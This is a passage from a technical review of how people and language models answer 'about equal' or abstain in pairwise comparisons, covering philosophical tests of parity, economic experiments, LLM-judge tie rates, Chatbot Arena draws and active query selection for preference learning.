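Under these rules, a worker who clicks at random when there are two known questions earns 160 cents a quarter of the time, or 40 cents on average. Skipping everything pays 90 cents, so the scheme could reward laziness. The employer can reduce that payment by adding known questions while keeping the maximum at 160 cents. With ten known questions, a worker who skips everything earns about 9 cents.

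The derivation assumes that workers maximise their expected bonus, but many people dislike risk. If a worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of her bonus, her break-even point rises from 75% to 87%, and she skips questions the employer wanted her to answer. Overconfident workers do the opposite and answer questions the employer wanted them to skip, as when someone feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time.

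The scheme needs questions with known answers to detect wrong answers. An employer could write such questions about the correct dose of a drug, but not about whether a clinician prefers thoroughness or brevity, because there is no answer key for her preference. If the employer used the majority's choice as the key, it would be paying her to predict other people's choices. If she prefers A but thinks 80% of her colleagues prefer B, she would earn more by choosing B.

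### Language models and the coin flip

Developers now often use language models as respondents, and the models' answers also depend on the options in the query. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave kidney dilemmas from McElfresh and colleagues' research to models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the version that required a choice, people chose against the majority in 17% of answers. For eight models, each run through the series 60 times, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

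Adding a "flip a coin" option made little difference. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than the other models, did so far less often than people did. The researchers then replaced it with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Abstentions stayed rare under every wording, although the rate changed noticeably for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

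Asking a single model 60 times is more like asking one person than asking a crowd. Some of McElfresh and colleagues' participants never used the coin either, so a model that never flips is within the human range. But a developer who uses such a model to stand in for the public would miss most of the public's indecision. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and may behave differently.

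Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller open models on 3,960 human decisions. Before training, none of the models flipped the coin. After training, they flipped it often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

The models missed some answers partly because they received the patients' features but no information about the person whose answer they were predicting. If one person flips and another chooses when shown similar patients, no model could predict both answers from those features. People in the first kidney study flipped in 30% of their answers, so a program that chose the flip option at random would disagree with the person 70% of the times it flipped. The best trained model predicted 65.8% of all answers correctly, about as well as a small neural network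 fitted only to the same data.

### Tie rates of model judges and human annotators

When a language model judges pairs, its tie rate can depend more on the prompt than on the items. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models compare 13,952 pairs of short arguments and answer "A", "B" or "Tie". One prompt gave only the question, another added three worked examples (including a tie), and the third listed criteria and told the model to think step by step. The table shows how often five of the models declared a tie on logical quality. Crowdworkers declared a tie on 14.4% of the same pairs.

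| Model | Question only | With examples | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50.7% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 28.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the models examples nearly eliminated Mistral-7B's ties but more than doubled Command-R-104B's. Each label was a majority vote over three runs, and unresolved splits counted as ties. The smallest models gave almost the same answers in every run, so splits can't explain Mistral-7B's 80.6% tie rate.

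Given examples, Mistral-7B declared fewer ties but did not judge the arguments carefully. It picked the second argument in 94.6% of the logic comparisons and the first in 85.3% of the rhetorical quality comparisons. This resembles the biased guessing in García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model, although the examples themselves may have caused the bias. Llama-70B agreed with the crowdworkers most often, on 53% of pairs, while declaring far fewer ties than they did, so matching the crowdworkers' tie rate is a poor test of a judge. These models are several generations old.

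In a small test, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that more recent model judges declared ties at similar rates to one another. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compared a language model's responses to 150 prompts before and after further training. Four model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, declared ties on 23% to 27% of pairs. Three human annotators declared ties on 34%, 39% and 47%.

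The gap between models and humans is hard to interpret because the two groups had different rules. Each model judged every pair in both orders. If it preferred a different response each time, the researchers recorded a tie. If it declared one tie and one preference, they recorded the preference. The human annotators saw each pair once. Their instructions assigned a single button to responses of comparable quality and to cases where neither was clearly better, so pressing it could mean indifference or some forms of doubt. The annotators were unpaid volunteers without expert training, who had little incentive to think carefully about close pairs.

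The three annotators had the same instructions, so the differences between them are more informative.

| Annotator | Trained model better | Tie | Original better | Rao-Kupper d | Rao-Kupper δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 1.13 | 1.31 |

The last two columns come from solving Rao and Kupper's formulas using each annotator's totals, as if all 150 pairs had the same value difference. The estimates of d are almost identical, which suggests that the annotators agreed about how much the training had helped and differed mainly in their willingness to declare a tie. The match is this close partly by luck, since each annotator preferred the original model only 12 to 17 times. With Davidson's formula, the estimates of d range from 1.57 to 1.73.

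## Tests that tell indifference from inability to judge

An annotator who declares many ties may find many pairs equal, or she may often be unable to judge. Separate buttons for the two cases help only if she knows which case applies. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for indirect tests. Most of these change the query slightly and check whether she still declines to choose.

### Improving one option

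Suppose a clinician has declined to choose between the two stent answers, and a researcher then adds a useful reference to A, making A+. If the clinician was indifferent between A and B, anything better than A is also better than B, so she should now choose A+. The cardiologist who is torn between caveats and brevity may still decline, because the reference doesn't help him weigh one against the other. The psychiatrist may also decline, because although she can see that the reference improves A, the improvement is small compared with what she doesn't know about both answers.

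Philosophers call the reasoning behind this test the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it in 1974, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong with using it later. The premises are that neither A nor B is better than the other, that A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. It follows that A and B are not equally good. In Chang's example, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and finds neither better. An extra $1,000 in salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one.

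Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose that adding one dollar of salary can never change a legal career from worse than a philosophy career to better. Law is better than philosophy at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then change law from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers can't be equally good at that salary.

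### What the abstention could mean

Philosophers disagree about how A and B compare if they are not equally good. Some deny that we know A and B are unequal. They think that one option is better or the two are equal, and that we can't tell which. Donald Regan raised this objection to Raz.

Chang replies with a case where there seems to be nothing left to find out. A drinker judges that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Chang argues that the drinker has authority over what tastes better to her. Jeff McMahan objected that her memory of the coffee may fade before she tries the tea, so Chang suggests comparing two dresses side by side instead. This reply doesn't apply to the stent answers, because a clinician can be wrong about which answer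 would help a patient. For such cases, Chang imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is better.

Raz's side holds that the options are incomparable, so it is false that either is better and false that they are equal. John Broome has explored the idea that "better than" is vague. A and B would then be a borderline case, as some men are borderline bald, and it would be neither true nor false that A is better. The dollar-by-dollar argument resembles the old puzzle in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. In a later paper, Chang accepts Klocksiem's point that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness and can't establish incomparability alone.

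Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo and ending with the hopeless Talentlessi, in which each is slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative. If one small step never turns a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. But neither is more creative, and the small-improvement argument rules out equality, which leaves parity. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) examines whether this chain of small steps is a version of the baldness puzzle.

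A clinician who won't choose between A+ and B fits all of these accounts, so her behaviour can't show which one is correct. If she is ignorant, there is a true value difference that an analyst could try to find, but if the options are incomparable or on a par, no single number d describes how they compare for her.

### Improvements that people don't notice

Someone with a perceptual threshold can also keep abstaining after an improvement. Suppose a clinician follows the Rao-Kupper model with δ = 1 and values A and B equally. If adding a new reference to A produces A+ and raises its value by 0.2, her chance of reporting a tie with B stays at about 46%. Researchers should therefore check that she reliably picks A+ over A.

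Chang anticipates part of this problem. She grants that people can miss an added grain of sugar, but points out that coffee and tea taste very different, so the drinker does notice a difference. However, the drinker could notice a large difference in taste and still perceive only a small difference in how good the drinks are.

Even an improvement that the clinician notices may not break the tie between A and B. Suppose there is no noise, so she reports a tie whenever the value difference is between −1 and 1, and B is better than A by 0.5. If A+ is better than A by 1.2, she prefers A+ to A. But A+ is better than B by only 0.7, so she still reports a tie between A+ and B.

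Improving A a second time solves this problem. If the clinician notices both improvements, each is worth more than δ, so the twice-improved answer is better than A by more than 2δ, and B can't be within δ of both. If she still ties B with both, she can't be using a single threshold.

Exact indifference is transitive, so a respondent who finds A equal to B and B equal to C should find A equal to C. If she reports ties between A and B and between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A, she can't be exactly indifferent across all three. This pattern doesn't rule out a threshold for noticing differences, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

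Because judgments are noisy, researchers would have to repeat each comparison and assume that her threshold is the same for every pair. But two versions of one answer are easier to compare than two different answers, so a clinician might notice a difference of 1 between versions and miss a difference of 3 between different answers. She would then fail the two-step test because of limited discernment, without any conflict.

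### What choices alone can show

The tests so far rely on an abstention button. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to tell the two states apart from choices alone. Economists had commonly held that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete, meaning that the person ranks every pair or is indifferent. Suppose an observer knows every option a clinician would be willing to pick from each set:

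| Answers on offer | Indifferent between A and B | Unable to compare A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Either | Either |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | Either |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The choices in the last column violate a standard principle of rational choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the first row she is willing to pick A when B is available, so under the axiom she must be willing to pick A whenever both are on offer and she is willing to pick B. In the last row she accepts B and rejects A, because A+ is a better version of A but not of B.

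Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one that allows this pattern. Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, links the weaker axiom to a rule under which a person never chooses an option when a better one is available, and for each option she rejects, she chooses a better one. In the last row, A+ is better than the rejected A, and nothing on offer is better than B.

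This method needs more than one click per query, because a click on B doesn't show whether A was also acceptable. Danan explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that a choice reveals a preference directly only if one assumes that preferences are complete. Researchers can ask the same question many times, and *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method to choices that vary.

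With repeated forced choices, one would compare how often A+, a slightly improved version of A, beats A and how often it beats B. In the Bradley-Terry model, these frequencies must be equal if A and B have the same value. Suppose a clinician splits evenly between A and B, but picks A+ over A in 95 of 100 trials and over B in only 55. Her even split was then not a sign of equal value, unless her choices between unlike answers are much noisier.

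### Experiments with money at stake

Economists have tested for incomplete preferences by raising a cash offer in small steps. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a method from Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) in which participants compare a lottery with a rising series of guaranteed sums. For each sum, they say whether they are sure they prefer the lottery, sure they prefer the money, or unsure. An indifferent person should be unsure at one sum at most, so a wide range of "unsure" answers suggests inability to judge. The method's weakness is that participants have no financial incentive to report this range accurately, because their payment depends only on a best-guess switching point that they name within it.

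Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) made participants give up an improved option if they wanted to postpone a choice. Suppose the original options are an even chance of £20 and a certain £8. A participant can commit now to an improved lottery or to £8.50 in cash, or she can keep the original options open and choose between them a week later. If she is indifferent between the originals, she should commit, because either improved option is better than anything she could get by waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore inferred that a participant who preferred waiting to both commitments had incomplete preferences. But she might have a clear preference today and wait because she thinks her mood or need for cash, and so her preference, may change during the week.

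In an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), participants could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device decide between them. The lottery and the bet each paid one of the same two sums. A person who is indifferent at one set of known odds should prefer the lottery once those odds improve, so indifference can't explain repeated use of the device. Half the participants used it more than once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that this behavior is incompatible with models of complete preferences in this design.

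A follow-up experiment tested whether such people wanted the randomness itself. Of those who used the device more than once, half always refused to pay a small amount for it, and about a third were always willing to pay. Cettolin and Riedl attributed incomplete preferences to the first group and a taste for randomizing to the second. But the second group may also include people with incomplete preferences, since someone who feels torn might pay to avoid deciding.

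Costa-Gomes and colleagues' experiments used five headsets with similar prices and different features. Participants saw all 26 sets of two to five headsets, and one group could answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset from one randomly selected set. In the second experiment, winners who had deferred on that set lost 50p of their £8 endowment, and winners who had chosen and then changed their minds lost £6. An indifferent person has no reason to defer, because she can pick any of her favourites for free and stick with it.

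About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the sets. In the first experiment, participants knew they could try on the headphones before their final choice, so they might have deferred to get information. In the second, participants couldn't try them on, but they deferred about as often. This suggests that people didn't defer mainly to get more information.

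Across both experiments, 71% of the people who could defer made choices with no reversals, compared with 57% of those forced to choose (p = 0.018). Part of this gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would also have looked consistent, the gap shrank from 14 points to 4.

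A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that forcing a choice makes people who can't decide inconsistent. Among those forced to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, but only 47% of the least decisive third were. Among those who could defer, 72% of the most decisive third and 78% of the least decisive third were fully consistent. Indifferent people who break ties at random would also reverse themselves, but in both groups, since they have no reason to pay for a deferral.

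However, a deferral cost 50p only if the person won and that set came up, so its expected cost was about half a penny. Someone could have paid that to avoid reading five product descriptions.

Results from other designs suggest indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 participants tick as many options as they liked in each set of gift cards. If a participant ticked every card in the set used for her reward, a random draw decided which one she received, so anyone with a preference risked getting a card she liked less by ticking them all. Participants ticked both options in 16% of pairs. The choices of 100 participants were close to those expected from stable, complete preferences, and 83% of these participants appeared indifferent between at least two options.

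This method assumes that participants can compare the cards. Someone unable to judge might also tick both and leave the choice to the draw. To tell indifference from inability to judge, a researcher could add £1 to one option and see whether the participant still ticks both.

Bouacida, an economist at Lancaster University, also found that indifference was widespread when participants could choose several options, this time with a small bonus for each extra one. Allowing for incomplete preferences, or for differences too small to notice, didn't explain any more of the choices. The bonus favours a finding of indifference because it rewards people for treating two nearly equal options as equal.

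### Repeated queries and response times

Most datasets contain no improved options or cash payments, so analysts have to look for clues in ordinary answers, such as whether people answer the same way twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response as before in 68% of repeated comparisons. A respondent with a value difference of 1.4 on every pair would be equally consistent, and so would one who guesses on 64% of the pairs and always gives the same answer on the rest.

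Repeating a forced-choice question can't distinguish indifference from inability to judge, because a respondent in either state may pick A one day and B the next. Slovic's experiment with gift packages suggests that even consistent choices don't prove that she has a preference.

Repeating a query is more useful when there is a tie button, because someone who firmly judges the options equal should report a tie both times. However, a respondent who follows the Rao-Kupper model with d = 0 and δ = 1 would report two ties only 21% of the time. Letting the respondent read up on the subject between the two queries would be more informative. If she then chooses an option, her first abstention probably came from ignorance rather than conflict.

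Response times are also hard to interpret. Somebody may quickly call a tie between two copies of the same answer, but the psychiatrist may also abstain within seconds because she knows she can't judge. A slow response may come from somebody who is torn or from a clinician looking for a difference between two nearly equal answers. In Gerasimou's experiment, participants took 7.6 seconds on average when they ticked both options in a pair and 5.8 seconds when they ticked one, but he points out that the second tick itself takes time.

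### What predicts a draw between language models

Analysts can also check whether people abstain mostly when options are close in value or mostly on certain kinds of question. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* with three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 search systems, and 30,000 of 17 models that process images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

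The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. In Elo, which comes from chess, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and a model rated 1100 should average 0.64 against one rated 1000. If they draw, the higher-rated model loses rating points in proportion to the shortfall of 0.14, and the lower-rated one gains the same number. With a typical step size of 32, each rating moves by 4.5 points.

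Tang and colleagues tested what happens when ratings ignore draws, using Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley-Terry. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. If the two models' estimated chances of winning were close enough, they predicted a draw. They set the cut-off on the first 5% of votes, using the ratings that update on draws, so that it wouldn't favour the ratings that ignore them.

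The table shows the percentage of results each system predicted correctly, with draws counted among the results. The last column averages the relative gains over all three datasets and includes a second measure, accuracy when systems can't predict draws.

| Rating system | Search: with draw updates | Search: without | Images: with draw updates | Images: without | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
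| Elo | 43.94 | 45.03 | 42.80 | 45.07 | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.28 | 47.29 | 46.96 | 47.46 | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95 | 47.91 | 46.88 | 47.03 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86 | 46.90 | 47.17 | 47.45 | 0.5% |

The gains were small, but most were statistically significant. Dropping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gains didn't come from using less data. Ignoring draws also helped predict draws, whatever the cut-off.

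The researchers then looked for factors that do predict a draw. They had GPT-4.1 score the questions in 3,000 text comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on questions that scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws than average, and the other scores made no significant difference. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, except that draws were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps.

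Tang and colleagues conclude that most draws don't show that the models are equally strong. Voters may still have found the two responses equally good. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and a tie is the right verdict. The extra draws on easy, objective questions look much more like indifference than inability to judge. If voters often chose a draw because they couldn't judge, hard questions should have produced more draws, and the study didn't find that. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4.1 rated the questions and nobody measured what the voters knew.

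The weak effect of rating gaps is also consistent with a threshold model, which predicts a nearly flat pattern if most gaps on the site are modest. For example, if equally strong models draw 35% of the time and voters follow the Rao-Kupper model, a gap of 100 Elo points lowers the draw rate only to 33%, and a gap of 200 points lowers it to 26%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found more ties between evenly matched models, but it compared averages for pairs of models, which can reveal a trend too weak to help predict a single vote.

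The draws probably also include votes for "both are bad", since they make up a much larger share of the votes than the median tie rate of 11.4% in that study. A vote for "both are bad" doesn't imply that the responses are equal.

### Choices without a settled view

All these tests start from abstentions, but people also choose when they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two datasets where annotators rated single items from 0 to 100 (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). Repetition is a better test for ratings than for forced choices, because someone with a settled opinion of a response should give it a similar score twice.

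In 683 pairs of ratings from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the same annotator had scored nearly identical material. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, about 17% of pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording received scores more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

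The researchers sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, all with identical text, by cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real opinion, and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. These labels depend largely on the content. The researchers took erratic scores for a greeting to mean that there was nothing to have an opinion about, but for a question about Kanye West as a role model, they inferred that the annotator had been weighing different considerations. The ratings can't confirm either inference, and the annotator who scored the greeting may have misread the scale or stopped paying attention.

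In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The new verdicts may not be better. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour strict annotators whether or not they have thought harder.

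In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators know what they chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four of the 20 trials, that page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. They objected in 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

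Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it is weaker evidence of a missing preference than it first appears. The page showed one reply with no label and nothing to compare it with, so people may have preferred the reply they chose and then forgotten its wording. Some of the explanations matched the reply the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. A few described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had never objected to it. Wu also made the swaps after people had chosen, so a real dataset would still have contained their original choices. Testing whether choice blindness reflects the lack of a view would require comparing how often people miss swaps on close pairs and on clear ones.

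## Choosing queries when "about equal" is a possible answer

People answer erratically when a pair is hard to compare. An active learner can avoid some of these pairs, but the best query also depends on which answers it accepts. A query that is second best under forced choice can become the best when respondents can also answer "about equal."

### Volume removal

Robotics researchers have often chosen queries with a rule called volume removal. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of that answer if the hypothesis is true. The total then falls below 1, and the learner scales it back up. Volume removal picks the query with the largest expected fall in the total before rescaling.

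The rule looks sensible, because a hypothesis that made the answer unlikely loses most of its weight. But Bıyık and colleagues proved that no query scores higher than one that shows the same option twice. For two options the proof is short. Let p be the probability that the person picks the first option, averaged over the learner's hypotheses. If she picks it, the total weight falls from 1 to p, a drop of 1 − p. If she picks the second, the drop is p. The expected drop is therefore

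p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This quantity is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. A query with two identical options reaches this maximum, because the respondent picks each with probability 0.5 whatever her values are. With K options, the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and a query showing K copies of one option reaches it.

The answer to such a query gives no information, because every hypothesis loses exactly half its weight and rescaling the weights restores the original probabilities. The pair of stent answers, where d is 2 or −2 with equal probability, also has p = 0.5, so it scores no higher under volume removal than two copies of the same answer.

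The rule had still worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the score has many local peaks, and the software usually settles on one of the lower ones. The options there differ, so the answer is more informative than it would be at the highest peak.

### Information gain

Information gain avoids this failure by subtracting the part of the learner's uncertainty that comes from noise in the person's answers:

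Information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer given values)

H is the entropy in bits, and the expectation is over the learner's hypotheses. For two identical options the terms cancel, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

The subtracted part is large when the person would answer nearly at random under most hypotheses. Maximising the gain therefore favours questions that the learner can't predict but the person can answer with confidence. Bıyık and colleagues point out that this requires no separate term for ease, and that computing the gain takes about as much work as computing the volume removed.

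The advantage depends on people making more mistakes on close pairs. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) compared information gain with a simpler rule called disagreement. Under this rule, the learner trains several reward models and picks the pair on which their predictions of the preferred option split most evenly, however small the predicted differences are. A pair with d = 0.1 or −0.1 therefore scores as high as one with d = 1.5 or −1.5, although their information gains are 0.002 and 0.31 bits respectively.

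With the several-model method, choosing queries by disagreement gave the best results on three of five simulated tasks, choosing by information gain on one, and choosing at random on one. But a program labelled the pairs and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Even the closest pairs got correct labels, so the learner had nothing to gain by avoiding them. Each figure was an average of only three runs.

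### A tie button can change the best question

Suppose the learner has two equally likely hypotheses about a clinician. Under one, references add 4 points to an answer and brevity adds 2.5. Under the other, references add nothing and brevity adds 1.5. The learner can ask one of two questions:

- Query A shows the same answer with and without references, so d is 4 or 0.
- Query B sets a long answer with references against a short one without them, so d is 1.5 or −1.5.

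The table gives the information gain in bits, with ties following the Rao-Kupper model at δ = 1.

| Query and format | H(answer) | Expected H(answer given values) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forced choice | 0.825 | 0.565 | 0.26 |
| B, forced choice | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.31 |
| A, with a tie button | 1.329 | 0.918 | 0.41 |
| B, with a tie button | 1.582 | 1.230 | 0.35 |

Under forced choice, the learner asks query B. Query A is less informative because a clinician who doesn't care about references still picks the version with references half the time, while one who values them picks it 98% of the time. Seeing that pick raises the probability that the clinician values references from 50% to only 66%.

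With a tie button, the learner asks query A. The clinician now reports a tie 46% of the time if she doesn't care about references and 4% of the time if she values them. A tie is evidence that d is small, and here it raises the probability that she doesn't care about references from 50% to 92%.

On query B, a tie has a probability of 30% under both hypotheses, because d is equally far from zero either way, so a tie leaves the learner's probabilities unchanged. The gain still rises a little because the weakest impressions now lead to ties instead of choices. The remaining choices point to the correct hypothesis 89% of the time, up from 82%.

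If the learner ignored every tie, query B would keep its 0.35 bits and query A would fall back to 0.26. The reversal therefore comes entirely from the information in the ties. Ties help when the hypotheses disagree about whether someone cares at all, while forced choice works well for learning which option she prefers.

These gains depend on the tie model. Under Davidson's model with the same share of ties at d = 0, query A is worth 0.24 bits and query B 0.19. The learner still asks query A, but both queries are worth less than under forced choice. In that model the tie button turns the same share of correct and mistaken choices into ties, so the remaining choices are no more reliable, and a tie on query B gives the learner no information. Whether a tie button speeds up learning therefore depends partly on how people use it, which is an empirical question.

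A tie button also changes the score that volume removal gives to a query with two identical options. With three possible answers, the maximum score is 0.67, reached when each answer has a probability of one third. Identical options score slightly less, 0.64, at δ = 1, but they reach the maximum again when δ is ln 2, or about 0.69, because they then tie exactly a third of the time. Bıyık and colleagues' conclusion that the button stops this useless query from being the best one therefore holds by a small margin at δ = 1 and fails at δ = ln 2. The query's information gain is zero for any known δ.

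### Experiments with simulated users

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks. One was an abstract system with linear dynamics. In the other three, the learner had to find out how a user wanted a car to drive near another vehicle, a robot to toss an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot to reach for something among obstacles. In the driving task, for example, the user might care about speed, staying in the lane, heading and distance from the other car.

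For each task, the researchers created 100 simulated users with random weights on such features. The learner chose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs, and δ was 1 whenever users could answer "about equal". The researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, with and without the tie button. The tie button improved learning under both rules. Repeating the comparison on three of the tasks without limiting the learner to a fixed pool of pairs gave similar results.

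The tie button also consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, in which a user picks the option that is worse by her own values. This follows from the model that generated the answers. At d = 0.5, a Rao-Kupper user picks the worse option 38% of the time when forced to choose and 18% of the time with a tie button at δ = 1. The simulation shows how much such users would help a learner, but not whether real people would make fewer mistakes.

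The faster learning could come from fewer wrong answers or from the information in the ties. To separate the two, the researchers ran a version in which users could still answer "about equal", and so still made fewer mistakes, but the learner ignored each tie and removed that pair from the pool. Ignoring the ties slowed learning on the driving, tossing and reaching tasks but made little difference in the linear system. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık's doctoral thesis, reports the same test.

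The researchers don't explain the exception. One possible reason is that most of the useful pairs in the linear system were like query B, where the hypotheses disagree about the direction of the preference and not its size. Discarding ties loses 0.15 bits on query A but nothing on query B, so ties would have carried little information in that system.

### Experiments with people

The same paper includes a study with human participants, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

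After each question, participants rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving and tossing. In those two settings, participants also watched what the robot had learned under each rule and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

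The study supports using information gain to choose questions, but it didn't test the tie button because all its queries were forced choices. When participants said they couldn't tell two options apart, the learner still received a choice between them.

Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) had already tested an uncertainty option with people in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*. Their learner, CLAUS, takes an uncertain answer as evidence that the two options have similar costs to the user. They report that it needed fewer queries than algorithms that forced a choice and was nearly as accurate.

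Participants judged which of two lines was longer, according to slides by Holladay and colleagues. Every question had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. The task also suited their interpretation of uncertainty, because someone who can't say which line is longer is usually looking at lines of similar length. A person comparing two medical answers may be uncertain for other reasons.

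The poster by Holladay and colleagues shows two labels for the third button, "About Equal" and "I am not sure", and lists the hypothesis that the label affects performance. A learner that treats both answers as evidence of similar costs would make a stronger assumption about "I am not sure", because a person can be unsure without judging the costs to be equal.

### When the threshold is unknown

In practice, the learner doesn't know a new user's δ. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues treat δ as another quantity to learn and describe two ways to choose queries. The more careful way is to calculate, for each possible δ, how much the learner would find out about the person's values from the query, and then average the results. This takes a lot of computation because the learner needs a separate set of hypotheses about values for each δ.

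The faster method counts information about δ and information about values together. The researchers accept that this reduces performance somewhat, since only the values matter in the end. In an extreme case, the method favors the useless query again. Suppose a clinician's δ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. Shown two identical answers, she would report a tie 10% of the time if δ is 0.2 and 76% of the time if it is 2. Her answer provides 0.36 bits of information, slightly more than query B does when δ is known to be 1. But all of that information is about how she uses the tie button, so the careful method gives this query a value of zero.

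They tested the faster method on 100 simulated users whose thresholds δ were spread evenly between 0 and 2. The learner, which knew only that δ couldn't be negative, learned more slowly than one that knew each user's δ but faster than one restricted to forced choice. The users followed the Rao-Kupper model, as the learner assumed, so δ was the only part of the response model it didn't know.

CLAUS groups its hypotheses by cost function so that it doesn't use questions just to learn the threshold. Each hypothesis combines a possible cost function with a possible threshold, which Holladay and colleagues call ε. The learner tries to rule out pairs of hypotheses with different cost functions, and gets no credit for separating hypotheses that differ only in ε.

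*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) models errors in users' answers with limits instead of probabilities. If a user prefers the first option, its value to her minus the second's must be greater than −ε, which allows for a mistake. If she is indifferent, the difference must lie between −ε and ε. The learner keeps every set of values that fits all the answers under some permitted combination of errors. A tie therefore rules out large differences in both directions, while a preference rules them out in only one.

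### When the threshold is wrong

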